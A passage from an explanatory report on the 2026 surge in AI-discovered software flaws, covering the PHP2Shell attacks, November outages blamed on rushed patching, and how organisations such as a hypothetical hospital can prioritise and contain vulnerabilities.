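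Perkal expected the exploits to improve, and they did. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* describes the first confirmed successful attack, on honeypots run by the researcher Adel Karimi. The attackers made the server reveal part of its memory, then used that information to run a command.

The best-documented victims were security devices. On 26 October another firm, Dream Research, reported that attackers had combined the PHP flaws with a Linux kernel flaw to take full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Palo Alto's own researchers confirmed the results. From 30 October attackers also hit Check Point's security gateways, installing back doors and tools for destroying virtual machines, according to Infosecurity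 Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some of its experts thought the threat had been overblown. The number of attempts is a poor guide to the threat, because one script can send a million requests that all fail. Hacktron found that an exploit built for one PHP server rarely works on another. The best closed models could adapt the exploit in hours, but the open-weight models Hacktron tried could not.

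### Installing the fix

The difficulty of the attack probably protected more sites than fast patching did, since there were few break-ins even though many servers stayed unpatched. Wiz found that the number of exposed, vulnerable machines fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that a month after the release, the scanning company Censys still considered more than half of some 50 million exposed servers unpatched.

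The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Wiz sells cloud security, so its data presumably comes from organisations that pay attention to security, while Censys scans everyone from outside. Outside scans can also count safe servers as vulnerable, because a distribution may add the fix without changing the version number, and miss vulnerable ones, because many administrators now hide the version.

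Old versions are a large part of the problem. Tom's Hardware reports that at the time of the emergency, 73% of PHP installations were on versions that no longer get regular updates. PHP published minimal source-code changes for these versions, but someone had to build and install the patched software. Customers of shared web hosts had to wait for the host to do it.

Others didn't know they had PHP because it was built into products such as firewalls. By 28 October the Dutch cybersecurity centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

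Installing an update doesn't always install the fix. Hacktron describes how the Linux distribution Alpine tried to protect its server for GitLab, a tool for managing source code. Alpine first installed version 19.3.4 by mistake instead of the patched 19.3.5. After attackers had targeted the server, Alpine moved to 19.3.6, but the server was still vulnerable. The fix was a change to the Ruby programming language that GitLab includes only in its official packages, and Alpine was using ordinary Ruby. Alpine found no sign of a break-in but couldn't rule one out, so it rebuilt the server and reset every password.

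In early August, Plex, which makes a program for streaming films from a home computer, released a fix for flaws in the program. A researcher published a description of the flaws on 16 October, and by the next day attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software on machines that still lacked the update. Releasing the fix sooner would not have helped those users, who had already had two months to install it.

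### How many flaws attackers use

*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted about 100,000 CVEs published in 2026 by mid-November, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363. That is one in 73, compared with Google's figure of one in 431 for flaws disclosed up to August. Such counts depend on who is watching for attacks and what they accept as proof. VulnCheck probably accepts more kinds of evidence than Google does, and the later date explains little of the gap.

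VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, which Garrity takes as a sign that the danger was oversold. At VulnCheck's overall rate, attackers would have used about six. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 16, so the shortfall is weak evidence at best. Recently published flaws have also had less time to attract attackers.

Attackers use AI to make exploits. In May, Google disclosed a zero-day that a well-known criminal group had developed with AI and planned to use in a mass attack. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* gives the details Google was willing to release. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, a second check after the password, in a popular open-source administration tool. The code had the heavy explanatory comments typical of a language model and a made-up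 severity score. Google warned the maker, which patched the flaw before the attack began.

Google couldn't tell whether AI had found the flaw or only helped to exploit it. John Hultquist, its chief threat analyst, called the case "probably the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, because Google recognised AI's role from traces such as the comments and the invented score, and an attacker who removed them would leave much less evidence.

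### Whether more known flaws mean more breaches

Reuters asked seven security professionals this question in October, in a report carried by The Indian Express. All agreed that defenders have less time than they used to, but they disagreed about whether attackers would benefit much.

Stenberg argued that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are hard to exploit, which fits his experience with curl. Ramy Rahman, of the security company ArmorCode, said that more disclosed flaws don't necessarily lead to more successful attacks. Garrity expected many more emergencies for anything connected to the internet. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, predicted that every week would feel like a catastrophe for a couple of years, but that people would be better off afterwards because so many old flaws would be gone.

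Part of the disagreement is about what limits attackers. If they lack usable flaws, each new one is an opportunity. If they already have more flaws than they have the time or skilled people to exploit, another thousand would make little difference, but a tool that builds exploits quickly and with little expert work would help them a lot.

The counts support Rahman, with caveats. In Google's data, attackers used roughly two-thirds more flaws a month in 2026 than in 2025, while monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August alone. Attackers therefore used a smaller share of the available flaws, even though the total rose. Neither figure measures the number of victims. A single flaw in a widely used firewall can lead to thousands of break-ins, while another may be counted because someone attacked one honeypot.

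The counts also miss attacks that nobody detected, and often record the others late. One example is a flaw in cPanel, software that many web hosts use to manage their servers. rfxn's *CVE-2026-41940 (cPanel/WHM SessionScribe)* (2026) traces 17 days of quiet probing in April before the maker disclosed the flaw, followed by a 72-hour surge once an exploit was public. Anyone counting attacks as they became known would have seen only the surge. An intruder who got in early and stayed quiet might not appear in any count for months, so the figures for late 2026 are likely to rise.

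Sophos's withdrawn report was wrong in the other direction. Early figures for any emergency can be too high or too low, and the careful investigation that corrects them usually comes after the news coverage.

### The outages of November 2026

Rushing patches also carries risks. In October, many owners of PHP sites deliberately shut them down. In November, a run of failures led officials and security experts to ask whether hurried patching was now breaking things by accident. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

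Most of the table comes from Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*, and some of the causes come from PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*.

| Organisation | Began | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | Email, Teams and Copilot, for about a day | A defect in a network fix, introduced in July |
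| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | All US flights grounded for over four hours | A router replacement; unstable old equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Delayed payments | A software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Delayed departures | None reported |
| Apple | 17 November | App Store and Apple Music | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | Website and app sign-ins | A "technical issue" |
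| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | A classified internal network | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA |

The NSA's outage is the only one that an official tied directly to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems patched after the PHP alert had not come back up as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency attributed the outage to maintenance, which is consistent with his account because maintenance normally includes installing patches. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, but she said only that she suspected multiple patches were to blame.

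Microsoft's failure involved a fix that it had begun installing in July, three months before the PHP emergency. The company said that AI had not caused the problem but didn't say what the fix was for. The FAA was replacing hardware. Apple's update may or may not have been a security patch. An unnamed source at a major bank told Reuters that the bank was rushing to apply patches, which shows the pressure on banks but doesn't explain JPMorgan's bug.

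Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, nevertheless thought rushed fixes had caused the disruptions in general. Clayton himself told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

Outages with separate causes can still become more common for a shared reason, such as organisations installing more updates. If each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious failure, an organisation that installs 60 updates in a year has about a 6% chance of at least one failure, and one that installs 1,200 has about a 70% chance. The real increase is smaller because software makers combine many fixes in one update. Skipping tests would raise the risk again by making each update more likely to fail. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of the company A Security, says emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full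 testing.

Reporters were looking for more outages after the first two made the news, which may make seven in six days look more unusual than it was. We can't tell whether patching was responsible without knowing how many outages of this size happen in an ordinary month and which of the changes behind these seven were security fixes. The companies have mostly not released this information.

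## Choosing what to fix first

Most organisations have more known flaws than they can fix. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 open flaws and its staff can fix 500 this quarter. Attackers will use 140 of the 10,000, but the staff don't know which ones. That share, 1.4%, matches VulnCheck's count of exploited CVEs for 2026, which The Business Times reported.

If defenders choose their 500 repairs at random, they can expect to fix 7 of the 140 flaws that attackers will exploit. With a method that has 20% precision, meaning that attackers will exploit one in five of the flaws it selects, they fix 100. The method's coverage, the share of exploited flaws it selects, is 71%. Even with perfect foresight, precision could not exceed 28%, because 360 of the 500 repairs would go to flaws that nobody exploits.

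### Severity scores, forecasts and the list of known attacks

Many organisations start with the most severe flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out its formulas. In version 3.1, the score is usually

8.22 · AV · AC · PR · UI + 6.42 · (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)),

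rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The first four terms depend on how close the attacker has to be (AV), whether the attack needs special conditions (AC), what privileges the attacker must already have (PR), and whether a victim has to do something (UI). The other three measure harm to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. A different version applies when the harm can spread beyond the vulnerable component.

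An assessor picks each value from a short list. The most severe values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85 for the attack and 0.56 for each kind of harm, which produce a score of 9.8. The photo gallery flaw would score 8.8 because the victim has to visit a page, which lowers UI to 0.62. Because there are so few possible values, thousands of flaws tie at exactly 9.8. The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone is likely to attack.

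The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day. A machine-learning model calculates them from data such as the flaw's age, the words in its description, mentions online and any published exploit code. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) says the model also accounts for the day of the week. The model learns which of these factors were associated with past attacks, as recorded by honeypots and other sensors.

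EPSS scores can change quickly. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw published on 19 December 2025 whose score rose from 3.5% after a week to 63.8% after 30 days. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used.

CISA's list doesn't rely on forecasts, but it is short, and CISA adds a flaw only after someone has detected an attack that exploits it. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 CVEs on the list, compared with 4,599 on a similar list from VulnCheck that includes all of CISA's.

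### How well the methods predict attacks

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS with the common rule of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more. That rule selects half of all CVEs. EPSS version 4 reached similar coverage while selecting only 6%. Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it, and tested it against the same kind of sensor data the model is designed to predict.

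Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a harder test on 38,368 CVEs from March to December 2025 and 15,141 from the first three months of 2026. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, removed flaws that CISA had already listed, selected the top 5% by each method, and checked which flaws CISA listed in the next 180 days.

| Method and test | Flaws selected | Precision | Coverage |
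|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more, Empirical Security | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS v4, Empirical Security | 6% | 47% | about the same |
| CVSS, 2025 flaws | 5% | 0.26% | 5 of 40 |
| EPSS v4, 2025 flaws | 5% | 0.83% | 16 of 40 |
| CVSS, early 2026 flaws | 5% | 0.53% | 4 of 11 |
| EPSS v4, early 2026 flaws | 5% | 0.40% | 3 of 11 |

The precision figures differ so much because the two tests count different things as exploitation. Empirical Security's data show activity against about 12,000 flaws a month, several times the total on either list. Some of that activity is presumably scanning or attempts that would fail. In the 2025 test, CISA later listed only 40 of the 38,368 flaws, so even a 5% selection that included all 40 would have had a precision of about 2%.

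The hospital also has a 5% budget. At the 2025 rates, CVSS would catch about 18 of the hospital's 140 dangerous flaws and EPSS would catch 56. At the early 2026 rates, CVSS would catch 51 and EPSS 38. The 20% precision in the opening example is therefore optimistic.

The 2026 result is too small to show that CVSS had become the better method, and it depends on the tie-breaking rule. Of the 758 flaws that CVSS selected, 589 came from a group of 1,434 that all scored 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo took the oldest first. Choosing differently from that group could have caught between one and five of the exploited flaws. In the 2025 test, CVSS could not have caught more than nine under any tie-breaking rule, so EPSS's lead there is more solid.

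The removed flaws include 92 from 2025 that CISA had already listed by day 30, more than twice the 40 it listed in the following 180 days. A hospital that checks the list daily and fixes whatever appears on it would fix most of these flaws without any forecast, although some attackers would exploit them before the hospital did so.

EPSS works better for ranking flaws than for triggering a fix at a set score. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that, before they were listed, fewer than 20% of the flaws CISA listed had scored above 0.5 and about 22% had no score. A hospital that waited for a 50% forecast before patching would have missed most of them.

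### Exposure, privilege and value

EPSS covers attacks anywhere in the world. The hospital also needs to know whether an attacker could reach its own copy of the software, and what they would get. If p is the chance that attackers use the flaw, r the chance that they then break into this particular machine, L the resulting loss and h the hours needed to fix it, the staff should start with the largest values of

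p · r · L / h.

Here are four invented flaws that each take the same time to fix.

| Where the flaw is | CVSS | Attackers use it (p) | They break in here (r) | Loss (L) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test server with no internet access | 9.8 | 10% | 1% | $20,000 | $20 |
| Browser on staff laptops | 8.8 | 5% | 10% | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Server that controls all staff accounts | 7.8 | 5% | 2% | $10 million | $10,000 |
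| Public appointments website | 7.5 | 5% | 50% | $400,000 | $10,000 |

Ranking by CVSS score would put the test server first and the website last. The website matters because anyone on the internet can reach it. The accounts server is hard to reach, but its software can log in as any user, so an intruder there could get into almost everything else.

The hospital will have to guess most of these numbers, but rough guesses are enough to separate $20 from $10,000. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a similar method. Its *Security Standard* (2026) multiplies a flaw's impact by how viable an attack is, then takes into account the machine's value, its exposure and the protections around it. Staff must consult EPSS but may not rely on it alone.

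Some evidence supports giving exposure so much weight. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, attacks on remote services, phishing, and the misuse of valid accounts. Ranking software flaws would not prevent the last two.

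Forecasts are least useful for systems that criminals rarely attack. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and found wide disagreement among them. Substation equipment had very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it, but that would not deter a hostile government. EPSS also looks only 30 days ahead, which makes the risk look small for equipment that gets one update a year. If the 30-day chance p stays constant, the chance over a year is 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), so 1% becomes 11.5%.

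Ranking flaws one at a time can also miss exploit chains. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* gives the example of a flaw in an exposed web server and another in the system that checks logins inside the network. Neither looks urgent alone, but together they could give an attacker control of the whole network. Securin sells help with such problems, but its point is sound. In the formula, the server flaw raises r for the login flaw, so staff should recalculate r for everything behind a machine they can't fix promptly.

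### Official deadlines

The US government now sets its deadlines with a decision tree. Carnegie Mellon University introduced the method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in 2019. SSVC replaces the score with a few questions whose answers lead directly to an action.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued on 10 June, uses four criteria: whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the result for all 16 combinations.

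| Exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if not on the list | Deadline if on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
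| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus investigation |

The investigation is meant to find out whether someone has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA advises staff to save the contents of the machine's memory before patching, because switching the machine off would erase that evidence.

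Civilian federal agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires its suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date. The table is easy to use if someone has answered the questions. In its directive, CISA promises to answer them for every CVE, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found in June that CISA had done so for only 45.8%. Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells the missing answers.

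British guidance gives more weight to the type of system. The NCSC's basic periods for installing updates date from 2024, when The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* reported them. Barnett's *When a patch can't wait* describes the current advice on flaws that attackers are already using. DWP's own deadlines date from June 2026 and also apply to its suppliers.

| Guidance | Flaw or system | Deadline |
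|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Internet-facing services | 5 days |
| NCSC | Operating systems and applications | 7 days |
| NCSC | Internal or disconnected systems | 14 days |
| NCSC | Some flaws under active attack | Under 24, 48 or 72 hours |
| DWP, modern systems | Critical | Block the attack in 12 hours, patch in 5 days |
| DWP, modern systems | High / lower | 7 days / 30 days |
| DWP, older systems | Critical / high / lower | 7 / 14 / 45 days |

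Companies that want to be certified under Cyber Essentials, the UK government's basic security standard, must meet a 14-day deadline for security fixes. Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) warned its members in May that this had become a hard requirement.

GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours, so even a three-day deadline can be too slow for an exposed machine. DWP comes closest to matching that speed with its 12-hour rule, because it asks staff to block the attack before they patch.

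### Whether to patch before testing

Testing an update first reduces the risk of an outage as costly as those of November, but the flaw stays open while the tests run. The hospital should patch first when

q · B > f · D,

where q is the chance of a break-in during testing, B the loss from a breach, f the added chance of a failure if it skips the tests, and D the loss from an outage. Only the *added* chance counts, since tests never catch every problem.

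If EPSS gives a flaw on an exposed server a 30% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, and the risk is steady, the chance over a five-day test is about 6%. If attackers who use the flaw would break into this server one time in three, q is about 2%. At $5 million per breach, waiting for the test costs about $100,000 on average. If skipping the test adds a 1% chance of a $500,000 outage, the average cost of skipping it is $5,000, so the hospital should patch at once. Even a 12-hour test would add about $10,000 in expected breach costs.

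The same flaw on an internal machine that runs blood tests would be harder to reach, because an attacker has to get into the network first. If only one in 1,000 attackers would reach it and the losses are the same, waiting five days costs about $300, so the hospital should test the patch before installing it. If staff found an intruder on the network, the one-in-1,000 estimate would no longer apply and they should recalculate the cost.

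With these losses, patching first is better whenever q is above 0.1%. For a flaw with a working public exploit on an exposed machine, q will usually be higher than that, so the hospital doesn't need precise forecasts to decide.

The hospital can partly control the outage loss. DWP requires staff to create a backup or restore point before patching and to roll out patches in stages, though they may skip the stages in an emergency. Updating five servers first and the other 95 an hour later adds little delay and could prevent one bad update from stopping everything. Faster testing would also help, and CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) suggests that AI could test patches on a generated copy of an organisation's systems.

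### Systems that are hard to patch

Some flaws have no patch, and others are in machines that nobody can safely update. The April essay on Schneier on Security separates systems that owners can patch from those they can't, and also covers whether a suspected flaw is easy to verify.

Flaws in web applications built from standard parts and hosted in the cloud may be hard to find, but engineers can confirm and fix them quickly, so the owner's main task is to keep updates automatic. Flaws in industrial equipment are often easy to find and confirm but hard or impossible to patch. A large cloud platform may run thousands of services at once, and a flaw that looks obvious in the code may be impossible to reproduce in the running system. The essay suggests having AI agents repeatedly try exploits against a realistic copy of the system until only the real flaws remain.

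For a machine that can't have a patch soon, the hospital has four main options.

The quickest option is to block the attack path. A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and can reject those that look like a particular attack, which is called virtual patching. Closing a network port can block attacks on a service that outsiders don't need. But a filter may block only one version of an attack. Researchers found further routes to the PHP flaw in the weeks after Calif's report, and a filter written for Calif's version might have let the others through. DWP therefore allows virtual patches only for a limited time, under continuous monitoring.

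A filter also affects the choice between patching immediately and testing first. If it stops 90% of attacks on the exposed server, the expected cost of waiting five days falls from $100,000 to about $10,000. That is still twice the expected cost of patching without testing, but the gap is small enough that waiting might be justified if the update is risky.

Switching off the vulnerable feature is more reliable, because an attacker can't use code that never runs. A hospital that doesn't need its old web-based printing service loses nothing by turning it off. Isolation goes further and cuts the machine's connections to everything it doesn't need, though staff may then have to walk to the machine to use it. Under the US rules, taking a machine off the public internet can extend a three-day deadline to 60 days, as long as the flaw isn't on CISA's list.

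The last option is to retire the scanner. A scanner that will never get another update has more known flaws every year, and every filter and firewall rule around it needs upkeep. If the hospital can't afford a replacement yet, DWP's practice is sensible. A named person accepts the risk in writing, and staff review the decision every three months, or immediately if attackers start using the flaw.

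### When ranking stops helping

The *Chrome Security Update FAQ* from Chromium, Google's browser project, recommends treating every update as equally urgent and installing it automatically. Google can't see every attack, so attackers may already have an exploit it doesn't know about. Publishing a fix also makes the flaw easier to exploit.

The way updates work strengthens this advice. A new version of Chrome may contain a hundred fixes, and users can't install only some of them. If each of 100 flaws had an independent 1.4% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one would be about 76%. The individual chances would be little help in deciding whether to install the update.

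But the advice depends on updates being easy. Chrome updates itself, and Google has already tested the new version on many machines. Updating a blood analyser may take an engineer's visit and a day without blood tests, so the hospital has to choose which analysers to update first. Automatic updates elsewhere can still leave it fewer flaws to choose from. Suppose 6,000 of the hospital's 10,000 flaws are in software that can update itself, and the 140 dangerous ones are spread evenly. Automatic updates then close 84 of the dangerous flaws. If staff pick 500 of the remaining 4,000 flaws at random, they close another 7 on average. The total of 91 is nearly as many as a method with 20% precision would catch without automatic updates.

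A more serious worry is that EPSS is trained on past attacks, most of them by people who had limited skilled labour and so preferred flaws with published exploits and many victims. If AI can write an exploit for almost any flaw, attackers may choose flaws for other reasons. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* also finds that EPSS favours flaws that sensors often detect being exploited, so EPSS may underrate the flaws a careful spy would use.

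So far there is little sign that EPSS's accuracy has collapsed. It caught 40% of the later-listed flaws from 2025 and 27% (three of 11) of those from early 2026. The drop could be chance, because if EPSS's true coverage had stayed at 40%, it would still catch three or fewer out of 11 about 30% of the time. Empirical Security acknowledges that version 3 slowly became less accurate over two years, but retraining can correct such drift. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 raised the model's ranking score from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data, where random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. However, the model can learn attackers' new habits only after those habits have appeared in attacks.

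CISA's decision tree depends less on past behaviour, though one of its questions is whether an attacker can automate the attack. If AI made the answer "yes" for every flaw, the deadline for fixing an unlisted flaw on an internal machine would move from the next upgrade to 60 days, and the deadline for one that gives total control of an exposed machine from 14 days to three. The tree would still separate exposed machines from internal ones. As forecasts become less reliable, the hospital should rely more on exposure and on the loss a breach would cause, which it can assess without predicting which flaws attackers will choose.

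No ranking can make up for a large enough increase in attacks. If attackers came to use 20% of flaws instead of 1.4%, 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 flaws would be dangerous, and at least 1,500 of those would remain after the staff fixed 500. The staff would then do better to spend some of their time on firewall rules, since one rule can block access from the internet to hundreds of flaws at once, though an intruder already inside the network could still reach them.

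## Worst-case planning and containment

A hospital that can't fix its software flaws fast enough has to limit what an intruder can do and prepare to work without its computers. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to get ready for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell AI or security products, but governments have given similar advice. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement in which the Five Eyes intelligence alliance told boards that having controls is not enough and that leaders must be confident those controls will work in a real incident. Britain's NCSC had already advised organisations in October 2025 to plan how to keep operating without their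 IT and how to rebuild it quickly.

This advice makes sense because the hospital can't tell when its last serious flaw is gone, and many intruders get in with a stolen password anyway. Even a 2% chance of a major breach each year adds up to about a one-in-three chance over 20 years. A patch closes one flaw, but good backups help after any attack that destroys data, including one that nobody has thought of yet.

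### Average loss and worst loss

Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of a breach that costs it $20 million. For $300,000 a year it can buy prevention, such as faster patching, which cuts the chance to 2%. For the same price it can buy recovery, such as backups and rehearsals, which leaves the chance at 10% but cuts the loss to $6 million.

| | Chance per year | Loss from a breach | Expected loss per year | Chance of a $20 million loss within ten years |
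|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | 65% |
| Prevention | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 | 18% |
| Recovery | 10% | $6 million | $600,000 | none |
| Both | 2% | $6 million | $120,000 | none |

A hospital that wants to minimise its expected loss buys only prevention, because adding recovery would save another $280,000 a year, which is less than recovery costs. It buys recovery first if it wants to limit its worst loss instead. If its reserves can cover a loss of only $10 million, prevention alone leaves an 18% chance over ten years of a breach that would force it to close.

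Much of the disagreement between Mozilla and Saxe is about numbers like these. The fewer breaches there are, the less a recovery plan saves on average, so if AI removes nearly all the flaws that matter, a hospital could one day spend less on surviving breaches. But if prevention cuts the chance of a breach only to 3%, a recovery plan saves $420,000 a year and is worth buying after all. Nobody can measure a hospital's risk to within one percentage point, so when the averages are this close, it makes sense to base the decision on the threat of closure.

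### When everyone uses the same software

Expected loss can also hide how failures are connected. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of a disastrous breach each year, ten fail in an average year, and more than 20 fail in only about one year in 670. If all 1,000 instead depend on one program that has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average is still ten failures a year, but all the firms fail together in about one year out of 100 and none fail in the rest.

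The difference affects the total cost because failed firms compete for help. Suppose specialists can rebuild 30 firms every two weeks, and each failed firm loses $1 million a week until it is rebuilt. The table adds a middle case, in which the firms are split into ten groups of 100 and each group depends on a different program.

| | Chance that any firm fails | Average failures per year | Average cost per year |
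|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent firms | nearly 100% | 10 | $20 million |
| Ten groups, each sharing a program | 10% | 10 | $47 million |
| All sharing one program | 1% | 10 | $343 million |

When the firms all share one program, the last ones wait more than a year for their turn. Breaking up that dependence is therefore worth paying for even to someone who cares only about averages, provided they count the waiting. A single firm often won't count it, because its own chance of failure is 1% in every row and it can't do much about the queue.

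Running varied software probably makes most sense for the few components whose failure would stop everything, such as the system that checks logins, where a second, different system can take over. The April essay in CSO argues that variety will help defenders more broadly, because if AI lets organisations write custom programs on demand, an attacker could no longer use one flaw against everybody. But as Breunig pointed out, a custom program is searched for flaws only as much as its owner pays for. Custom programs written by the same AI model might also contain the same mistakes.

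### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Almost every organisation uses the same few encryption methods. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods now used online. Each company had made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical, so every correct implementation of an affected method has them, and careful programming can't remove them.

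The companies did not name the methods. Gongora, in *Digital security*, quotes Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, telling people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common ways for strangers to set up a secure connection. RSA relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Prince was giving planning advice and did not say that anyone could break a particular system today. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. The prime minister's spokeswoman said the NCSC agreed with the US government that there was no immediate, widespread threat.

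Cryptography also proves identity. A browser uses it to check that it has reached the real bank, and most software makers sign their updates with it so that a computer can reject a forgery. If attackers could forge those signatures, they could send malicious updates through the same system that delivers fixes, and an organisation that relied entirely on fast patching would have no other defence.

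The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers. The December findings do not affect the US standards for it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Britain has kept its target of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everything else. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection, but that the internal networks of some large organisations will take much longer. Whitehouse compared the job to preparing for the year 2000, when engineers had to check computer systems everywhere for faulty dates.

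The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't switch to new encryption immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. These measures limit new break-ins but can't protect messages that spies have already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data now to read later. A hospital record sent with the old encryption in 2030 that must stay private for 30 years is safe only if nobody breaks that encryption before 2060.

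The post-quantum replacements for today's cryptography are also shared components. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no product in use, but it shows that newer mathematics can also have undiscovered weaknesses. Engineers can hedge by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both to read a message.

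### The objection to worst-case thinking

Schneier (2010) argues in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* that worst-case thinkers imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. They ignore how unlikely the disaster is and the downsides of preventing it. They ask for proof that it can't happen, which nobody can supply, and treat their own ignorance as a reason to act. Worst-case thinking can also support opposite conclusions, such as rejecting a nuclear power station because it might melt down and building one because the country might otherwise run out of electricity.

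Schneier was writing mostly about terrorism and airport security, but the objection also applies to computers. At worst, installing an untested update could take down a whole hospital, and so could an intruder who gets in while the update is being tested. Because the worst results are the same, considering them alone can't settle whether to wait, but comparing their probabilities usually can. Disconnecting every machine for good would make the hospital very hard to hack, but patients would get poor care.

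Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors of accounting, worked out how much a cost-conscious organisation should spend in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let v be the chance of a breach with no extra spending, L the loss it would cause, and S(z) the chance that remains after spending z. The organisation should choose the z that minimises

S(z) · L + z.

Early spending usually buys the most protection, so the organisation should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of curves S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the original expected loss vL. (Other researchers later constructed curves for which the best spending is higher.)

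The hospital's expected loss is $2 million a year, so by this rule it should never spend more than about $740,000. Suppose spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, $200,000 cuts it to a third, and so on, which means S(z) = v/(1 + z/$100,000). The best amount to spend is then about $347,000, which lowers the chance of a breach to 2.2%.

The model includes the costs and probabilities that Schneier demands, but it leaves out much of what worries the pessimists. It treats a 1% chance of losing $20 million exactly like a certain loss of $200,000, even if losing $20 million would close the hospital. It requires a curve that nobody has measured for AI attackers. It also counts only the organisation's own losses. If a breach cost patients and suppliers another $20 million, the best level of spending for everyone combined would be about $532,000, but the hospital would have no financial reason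 to spend more than $347,000.

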